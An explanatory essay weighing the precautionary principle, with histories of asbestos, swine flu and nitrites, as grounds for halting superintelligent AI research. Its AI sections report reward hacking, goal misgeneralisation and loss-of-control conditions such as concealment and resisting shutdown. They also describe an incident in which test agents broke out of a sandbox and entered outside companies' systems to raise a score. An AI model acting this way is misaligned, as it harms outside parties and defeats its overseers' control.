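# Existential Risk Management and the Precautionary Case for Halting AI Research

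## Existential risk, precaution and the call to halt AI research

The central question in the debate over halting artificial intelligence (AI) research is whether to stop building superintelligent AI if nobody can show that it would be safe. Such AI, which does not yet exist, would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers think it could cause human extinction, others find that implausible, and the evidence so far does not settle the dispute. The argument for stopping anyway draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty about a serious threat does not excuse inaction, or even calls for action. The principle comes from environmental and health policy. Threats such as human extinction are the subject of a younger field, existential risk management, which covers research and policy work to identify, estimate, prevent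 and prepare for threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The proposal would place the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate safety to end a ban imposed without proof of danger.

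### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), and his original definition included both, so it covers outcomes that leave survivors. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples.

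Global catastrophic risk is a wider class than existential risk. It covers risks of death or severe loss on a global scale, including disasters from which humanity would recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom calls such a war "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover from it, and he places a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years in the same group. The same empire with no end in prospect would be an existential catastrophe. The distinction therefore depends on permanence rather than the number of deaths. Jehn and colleagues describe COVID-19 as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history.

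The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down. Greaves argues that extinction is catastrophic when it comes early. The loss then consists largely of the future humanity would otherwise have had, and its size depends on how long and how good that future would have been. A permanent ban on a technology that humanity turned out to need could, in principle, also count as an existential catastrophe.

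### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In the phrase "existential risk" the word risk has its everyday sense of a threat. Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, uses it more narrowly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates three situations:

- **Risk**: the possible outcomes are known, and so are their probabilities. Roulette is the standard case.
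- **Uncertainty**: the possible outcomes are known, but there are no reliable probabilities for them. A new pesticide may or may not harm bees, and nobody has yet run the trials.
- **Ignorance**: even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The pesticide may do something that nobody has thought to look for.

Under risk in the narrow sense there is a standard method. Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, its expected value. Suppose that a project brings a gain of 10 if it goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it ends in disaster, while doing nothing brings 0. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected value of the project is

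(0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × −1,000) = 9.9 − 10 = −0.1,

which is slightly worse than doing nothing. With a chance of 0.5% the answer is +4.95, and the project looks worthwhile. With a chance of 2% it is −10.2. Someone who knows only that the chance lies between 0.5% and 2% cannot tell from this calculation whether to go ahead.

If the possible loss rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and the gain stays at 10, the break-even probability, at which the project is worth exactly as much as doing nothing, falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Existential risks are hard to weigh because the stakes are so large that very small probabilities can decide the matter, and people are worst at estimating very small probabilities of events that have never happened. The *Encyclopedia* presents precautionary principles as one proposal for choosing in such conditions, but concedes that the most rational way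 to choose is far from clear.

Advanced AI is a case of uncertainty, unlike roulette, because the likelihood of the threat is unknown. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, that policymakers must prepare for a loss of control over AI whose likelihood, nature and timing all remain uncertain. Because the nature of the threat is also unclear, the case involves some ignorance as well, and a probability assigned to "AI catastrophe" covers events that nobody has described.

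### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools and the internet, with little human supervision. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data and then reward them for good results, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and cannot fully predict how the systems will behave.

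Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can fail to achieve this. First, the reward may be a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no more likely to be correct. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

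Bengio and colleagues argue that people would lose control of an AI system altogether only if three conditions held at once. The system must be able to undermine human oversight, for instance by concealing what it does, planning over long periods and preventing people from shutting it down. It must tend to use those abilities against oversight, either because it is misaligned or because somebody instructs it to. And people must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do serious damage. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement is largely about what future systems will be like and how people will use them, which makes it hard to resolve by testing present ones.

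Recursive self-improvement makes the worry more pressing. The term can loosely mean AI that helps build better AI, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human in the process. Capabilities might then grow faster than people could study and test them. Small faults might also accumulate. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood, until people lose control. It also describes a better possibility, in which well-aligned models find solutions to the alignment problem that humans have missed. The company says it is least certain about this part of the future.

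### Where AI stands in late 2026

How urgent this is depends on how close such systems are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, that figure for software tasks was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November 2026 the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

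The share of AI research that AI now does matters more to the question of a halt than the length of the tasks. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. Anthropic admits that lines of code are a crude measure, but an experiment it ran provides other evidence. The company gave Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the experiment complicates the case for a halt, because the automation that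 speeds up AI capabilities can evidently speed up some safety research as well.

Independent measurements are more modest but point in the same direction. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared one AI model with another, so it does not measure AI's total contribution. Another METR study from the same month, heavily redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

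None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement. Progress has been fastest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and judgment lags behind. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to automating research are becoming harder to measure. People who are waiting for better data before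 deciding on a halt may therefore not get it.

Alignment methods remain imperfect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of at least two outside companies. They did so to get a higher score on a security test, Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This looks like the first of the two training failures above, in which a score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted, but outside the laboratory. The incident fell well short of the scenario Bengio and colleagues describe, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But their statement five months earlier that the relevant behaviour appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory settings is already dated.

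### How precaution met existential risk

Precaution is often summarized as "better safe than sorry", and the idea owes much to cases such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded warnings about lung disease because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Society can learn from asbestos and regulate the next substance sooner, but an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it, or no way to recover. Someone persuaded by the asbestos case can therefore easily conclude that precaution should apply above all to existential risks.

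Bostrom, who did much to make superintelligence a subject of serious study, did not go as far as calling for a halt to AI research. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary" because it concentrates on preventing the worst and neglects the opportunities that risk-taking might create. Writing for the institute again a year later, Fuller observed that worry about existential risk had led some people to wonder whether it would be better to stop AI research altogether. He said this had given the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health policy, "a new lease on life". Fuller did not support this development and thought the concept of existential risk overrated.

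The philosopher Rupert Read defends a version of the precautionary principle for actions that could end in ruin. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?* explains that if some alternative carries no risk of ruin, advocates of such an action must show that its own risk is zero. No developer could show this for superintelligence, so the rule forbids going on if a halt carries no risk of ruin. If a halt could also end in ruin, for example by handing the technology to the most reckless developer, the rule no longer gives an answer.

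By the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and company leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then outpace human understanding and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, Fortune (2026) notes. In June, Anthropic had similarly argued that an option to slow or pause would be good for the world, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

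Signing such a statement falls well short of endorsing a ban and does not commit anyone to the precautionary principle. It does respond to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Environmental regulators have long faced that choice, with smaller stakes and more experience to go on. Does the precautionary principle they use carry over to a technology whose worst outcome nobody has observed? If so, does it support a halt to AI research, or only something milder? And how, if at all, does managing existential risk differ from earlier precautionary policies?

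## How environmental and health policy uses the precautionary principle

### From the Vorsorgeprinzip to Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle began in West Germany in the 1970s. Lawmakers worried about dying forests and polluted seas restricted substances they suspected of causing the damage, even though the evidence was still inconclusive. They called the idea the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("precautionary principle" in English), from a German word for providing against trouble in advance. The United Nations General Assembly recognized the principle in the World Charter for Nature in 1982.

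The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference in Rio de Janeiro. Six years later about 35 people from North America and Europe, among them scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, drafted a more demanding version at the Wingspread Conference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces both texts, which differ on nearly every point:

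| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | "Harm to human health or the environment" |
| Evidence | No "full scientific certainty" | Some causes and effects "not fully established" |
| Remedy | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Authorities should take precautionary measures |
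| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent of the activity |
| Procedure | No rule | Open and democratic, with a look at all alternatives, including no action |

Suppose a pesticide already on the market may be killing bees. Under the Rio Declaration, a minister should not wait for the science to be settled before acting if the damage would be serious and a cost-effective measure is available. The minister could still leave the pesticide on sale if any restriction would cost farmers more than it is worth, because Rio rules out only uncertainty as an excuse. The Wingspread Statement has no cost test, so it would require the minister to act even then, and the manufacturer to produce the evidence. Philosophers call versions like Rio's weak and versions like Wingspread's strong.

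Neither text settles how plausible a threat must be before it counts, or which measure should follow. Regulators need an answer to both questions.

### The European procedure

The European treaty in force in the 1990s mentioned the precautionary principle once, in its provisions on the environment, and did not define it. In April 1999 the member governments asked the European Commission, the European Union's executive, for guidelines. The Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which extends the principle to human, animal and plant health. The document is also meant to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for protectionism.

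The procedure starts with a scientific assessment, as complete as the data allow. For the pesticide, scientists ask whether it can harm bees, how much harm a given dose does, and how much of it bees take in. They then combine the answers into an estimate of how likely and how severe the damage is. The principle applies only if they find reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. They need not all agree, and officials should take account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

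Scientists often build caution into their figures, for instance by adding a safety margin when they set the acceptable daily intake of a chemical. The European Commission distinguishes this from the precautionary principle, which concerns what officials do with the results. It holds that how much risk society should accept is a political question, and that officials may decide to do nothing.

If officials do act, their options range from a research programme or a public warning to a total ban. The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, treat comparable cases alike, and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials have to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, although protecting health counts for more than economic considerations. They should not aim for zero risk, and should look for milder options, such as provisional limits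 or lower exposure, that would protect people equally well. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

A case from the United States shows how a measure milder than a ban can work. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe the 1970s debate over nitrites, preservatives used in bacon and other cured meat. Nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. No single substitute did everything they did, so a ban would have removed the cancer risk from nitrites but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to combine it with vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, inspectors could confirm the compounds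 in almost no bacon.

A precautionary measure in the EU is provisional but need not have an end date. It lasts as long as the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Meanwhile, the authorities must pursue the missing research and review the measure as results come in. Otherwise, a provisional ban could become permanent simply because nobody did the research. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health also requires a review within a reasonable time. The European Commission does not accept tight budgets or other political priorities as grounds for excessive delay.

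The same agreement governed the long dispute over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A WTO panel had required a numerical risk assessment showing some minimum degree of risk. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading and allowed governments to rely on qualitative evidence. The EU still lost the case in 1998 because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment, so even a precautionary measure needed some scientific support.

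### Medicines and the burden of proof

Most products may stay on sale until somebody shows that they are dangerous. In the EU, consumers and consumer associations usually have to prove the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the European Commission's guidelines. Officials can shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but the Commission refuses to make this a general rule.

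Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. The law treats them as dangerous until a company has shown scientifically that they are safe. A drug company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals, then on small groups of people and finally on larger ones, before a regulator decides whether it may go on sale. The regulator weighs the harm found in the trials against the benefit to patients, so a medicine can be judged safe and still have side effects. If evidence of harm emerges years after approval, the authorities can still restrict or withdraw the product.

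The two systems differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. An ordinary product stays on the market unless officials step in, so its users bear the risk, while a new medicine stays off the market, and patients it would have helped go without it. The Wingspread Statement would in effect extend the rule for medicines to any activity that threatens health or the environment.

### Asbestos

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, is the standard example of what happens without precaution. Mining of the most common type, white asbestos, began in Canada in 1879. In 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope, the particles were sharp and jagged, like glass.

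Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes what followed this warning. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that nine others from his workroom had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that employers now took great care to keep workers from breathing the dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

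British officials looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada considered the evidence sufficient to refuse cover to asbestos workers. Strong evidence came in 1930, when a British government study of 363 workers found asbestosis, a lung disease, in a quarter of them and in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job. Parliament responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

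Warnings about cancer met a similar response. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study, against the wishes of the company's directors, showing that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. By 1960 researchers in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that seemed to require only a few months' exposure. New British rules in 1969 took no account of either cancer. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and an EU ban followed in 1999.

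The disease's slow onset helps explain the delay. People fall ill 10 to 40 years after exposure, and dust levels were generally falling in the meantime. Employers and officials could always reply that conditions had improved since the people now dying had started work. It would take another 20 to 40 years to find out whether the new conditions were safe.

In 2001 Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos might kill another 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the following 35 years. They cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands that compared the Dutch ban of 1993 with a hypothetical ban in 1965, when most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma. The earlier ban would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. As late as 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* published the view that it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw a material that could save more lives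 than it endangered. But some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead in the 1940s, and by the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses.

The asbestos case was only partly a failure of precaution. From 1898 to 1930, officials had credible warnings but no proof, which is the situation the principle is meant for. The same is true of the early reports of cancer. After 1930, though, officials had good evidence of asbestosis and largely failed to enforce their own rules. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the collection containing the asbestos study, suggests that a lack of political will, which a rule about scientific uncertainty would not have fixed, mattered even more in such histories than a lack of trusted information.

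France banned asbestos in 1997 but temporarily exempted white asbestos products that had no safer substitute, and reviewed the exemptions every year. Canada challenged the French and EU bans at the WTO, which led to a ruling on how much evidence a government needs for such a ban. Canada lost before a panel in September 2000 and again before the Appellate Body in early 2001.

Many people regarded white asbestos as less hazardous than the other types, and Canada cited "controlled use", meaning safe handling, as an alternative to a ban. The Appellate Body accepted evidence that tended to show a risk, without requiring the risk to be quantified, and held that a government may rely on qualified and respected scientists who are in the minority. It found that controlled use was not a reasonable alternative, because nobody had demonstrated that it worked and workers would still have faced a significant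 risk. The total ban was therefore lawful.

### How often are the alarms false?

Asbestos was one of 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, which also covered radiation, benzene and overfishing. The agency asked experts on each hazard to date the first warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. All the cases were "false negatives", real hazards on which the authorities failed to act in time. Such cases show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but not how often warnings turn out to be right.

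The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) to a second volume acknowledges that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner's chapter was meant to fill this gap. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), for which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, finding 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

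To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have regulated the activity, and later evidence must have shown, with a confidence of at least 67%, that the suspected risk was not there. Only four cases met both. The chapter's full list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still inconclusive | 32 | Mobile phones |
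| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four false alarms occurred in the United States. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize to guard against losses from a crop disease, which did far less damage than expected. From 1977 the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism later proved irrelevant to humans. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The fourth was a vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976.

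Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The 88 cases are a list of complaints, most of them from a few books and articles, rather than a sample of precautionary measures, so the four false alarms among them don't give an error rate for precautionary regulation. The largest group, with 32 activities, is also undecided. If governments had regulated all 32 and every one proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

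The test is also lopsided, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". By that standard, hardly any suspected carcinogen could be counted as a false alarm.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that the 2007 study had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, the study did this in some cases because no safe level of exposure was known. In others, it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their main finding.

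A response to a real risk can also be excessive, and the count does little to measure this. One critic blamed precaution for the standstill in American nuclear plant construction after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and for the country's deeper dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that fear of accidents was not irrational, that radioactive waste was also a concern, and that rising costs had sharply reduced orders before the accident. They do not weigh the harm done by the fossil fuels burned instead.

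### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. Some of President Gerald Ford's advisers thought that the vaccine was safe and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The advisers voted unanimously to go ahead, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

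One member of the committee that advised on vaccines had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this in its meeting. The main objection was that distribution would take too long, as it had in 1957, when the flu arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. But there was some evidence that the new strain was mild. When British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none.

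About 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine. By mid-December the authorities knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The campaign cost more than $120 million, and the government faced over 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

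Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong on the evidence available at the time, since a pandemic could have killed millions, but it still caused harm. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, calls the downsides of a precaution, including any new risks it creates, the "price of precaution". Storing the vaccine would have avoided the injuries, but the response would have been slower if the pandemic had come.

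### What the cases have in common

Asbestos, saccharin and nitrites are identifiable substances, so officials could state exactly what a rule covered. The feared harms were also familiar, and doctors could diagnose cancer or lung disease and count the cases even while they argued about the cause. The Fort Dix virus was new, but officials knew from earlier pandemics roughly what an outbreak would do. Each case also had an authority with jurisdiction, such as the British factory inspectors or the US Food and Drug Administration.

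Most of the measures were also reversible. The American authorities eventually dropped the saccharin warning, and in the 1980s they began approving irradiated foods again. They could also stop the vaccinations, although they could not undo the injections already given. The European procedure depends on reversibility, because it lets officials act on incomplete evidence on the basis that they can continue the research while a measure is in force and lift it if the danger turns out not to be real.

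## What the principle says, and whether it is consistent

### Trigger and remedy

The many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure, which the philosophers Per Sandin (1999) and Neil Manson (2002) worked out. If an activity might cause serious enough harm, and the evidence for this is good enough, somebody should take a protective measure. The harm and evidence conditions together form the trigger, and the measure is the remedy.

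Whoever writes the rule can make each part stricter or looser. For the pesticide that may be killing bees, the harm condition could be any loss of bees or the collapse of wild populations. The evidence condition could be a laboratory result suggesting how the chemical might hurt a bee, or field trials showing that it does. The remedy could be anything from more monitoring to a ban. A rule that requires a ban because one laboratory result points to a small loss is very strong, while one that allows monitoring once field trials have shown a collapse is so weak that hardly anyone could object to it.

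Versions also differ in how firmly they call for the remedy. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) describes weak, moderate and strong versions. Weak versions merely permit officials to take precautions. Under moderate versions, the most common in legal texts, a possibility of severe and irreversible damage is a reason to act, but other reasons may outweigh it. Under strong versions, that possibility is sufficient reason to act, whatever the downsides.

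A version of the principle can be demanding in one part and lenient in another. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a rule that society should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a "scientifically plausible mechanism". The rule requires little evidence and imposes a severe remedy, but it covers few activities because few could end in catastrophe.

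The principle's meaning depends heavily on the word "plausible". David Resnik's version calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, but he does not equate plausible with probable. Scientists may call a threat plausible because it fits what they know or resembles a past event, even if they think it almost certainly won't occur.

### Acting, believing and deciding

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sorts versions of the principle by function. Some specify which option officials should choose, some set standards of evidence, and others prescribe a procedure for reaching the decision.

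A strict standard of evidence prevents false alarms but lets more real dangers go unnoticed. Scientists usually guard more carefully against false alarms, which would clutter science with untrue claims. A regulator may reasonably do the opposite, since wrongly declaring a pesticide safe could be disastrous. Critics reply that anyone who always gives more weight to evidence of danger will end up with a distorted picture of the world. But regulators can act on a cautious assumption without believing it. For example, toxicologists usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to get a limit for people. They do not claim that people are 100 times as sensitive, and they can replace the figure when better data arrive.

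As a rule of procedure, the principle governs how people argue and who has to produce evidence. Rio's Principle 15 can be read this way. Reversing the burden of proof is also a procedural rule, and it normally requires evidence that meets an agreed standard rather than proof of absolute safety. It also gives companies a reason to test their products. If a product is legal until someone proves it dangerous, the company that makes it may prefer not to know whether it is safe.

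### The dying lake

Anyone who uses the principle to guide action has to decide which rule to follow when nobody knows the probabilities. Two candidates are maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which is to choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall, in the worst case, from the best you could have done. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised an example in which the two rules lead to different choices.

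A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. People can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. All agree that iron acetate would harm land animals that drink the water, though this would be less bad than losing the lake. With a value of −12 for the death of the lake and −5 for the harm to the animals, the outcomes are:

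| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy misprints the first −5 as 5.) Under maximin, people should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17.

To find the regret for each cell, subtract its value from the best value in the same column:

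| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, people should treat the lake, because they could then fall short by at most 5.

The two rules would disagree even if the harm to the animals were much smaller. If that harm is *c* instead of 5, the largest regret from treatment is *c* and the largest regret from doing nothing is 12 − *c*. Minimax regret therefore favours treatment as long as *c* is below 6, half the value of the lake. Maximin favours doing nothing however small *c* is, because in the worst case the lake dies anyway and treatment adds the harm to the animals.

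Hansson accepts this result and considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, since it avoids the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Maximin fits poorly with a principle that grew out of frustration with inaction, because it favors inaction whenever a remedy has a drawback and the disaster might happen anyway. But minimax regret requires numerical values for the outcomes, while maximin needs only a ranking. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the principle cannot be identical to both rules, since they contradict each other.

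### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin can also be far too cautious. Suppose one option brings either 7 or 6, and another brings either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, passing up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's work on justice:

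- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner describes a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Few people would risk being shot for an extra $50. The lake case differs because the lake may die whichever option people choose. Gardiner's conditions make sense only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, so the remedy must reliably prevent the disaster.

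Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Under them, rules that often lead to different choices from maximin lead to the same one, so the case gives little guidance when a precaution is expensive or the gains are worth having. Critics of the principle would say people should obviously prevent a possible catastrophe at almost no cost, but real environmental decisions involve hard trade-offs.

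The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle, has proposed a version limited to catastrophic harm. It supports strong precautions against potentially catastrophic risks when nobody can assign a probability to the worst outcomes. In its boldest form, authorities follow maximin and try to eliminate the worst case. In a more modest form, they give extra weight to avoiding catastrophe but still consider the cost. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has developed a version with eight conditions specifying what counts as a catastrophe, how much officials must know and which measures are appropriate.

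### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's best-known objection is that officials cannot obey strong versions of the principle, which require them to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation creates such risks too. A ban on nitrites in meat, for example, would have made botulism more likely, so under a strong version officials could neither allow nitrites nor ban them. Sunstein considers weak versions trivial, because no reasonable person insists on certainty before taking precautions. Steel calls these two criticisms together the "dilemma objection".

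The objection that weak versions of the principle are trivial is easier to answer. Officials who take even a weak version seriously cannot insist on a cost-benefit analysis that needs probabilities nobody has, so they must find another way to decide. Not everyone already follows these versions, either. For decades, lack of proof was used as a reason not to act on asbestos.

Paralysis is a more serious problem, and Steel finds the usual replies to it inadequate. One is to require a minimum of evidence before a threat counts, but the side effects of a precaution may meet that standard too. Sandin suggests considering only the danger that a precaution is meant to address. A surgeon prescribing antibiotics to prevent infection would then ignore the possibility that bacteria will become resistant. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm. Others argue that the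 duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good, but a government may also cause harm by regulating. Another reply is that precautions can be milder than a ban, but mild measures can also have dangerous side effects.

Steel's solution is a stricter form of proportionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. Officials first set a safety target and define harm as failing to meet it. They then choose the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

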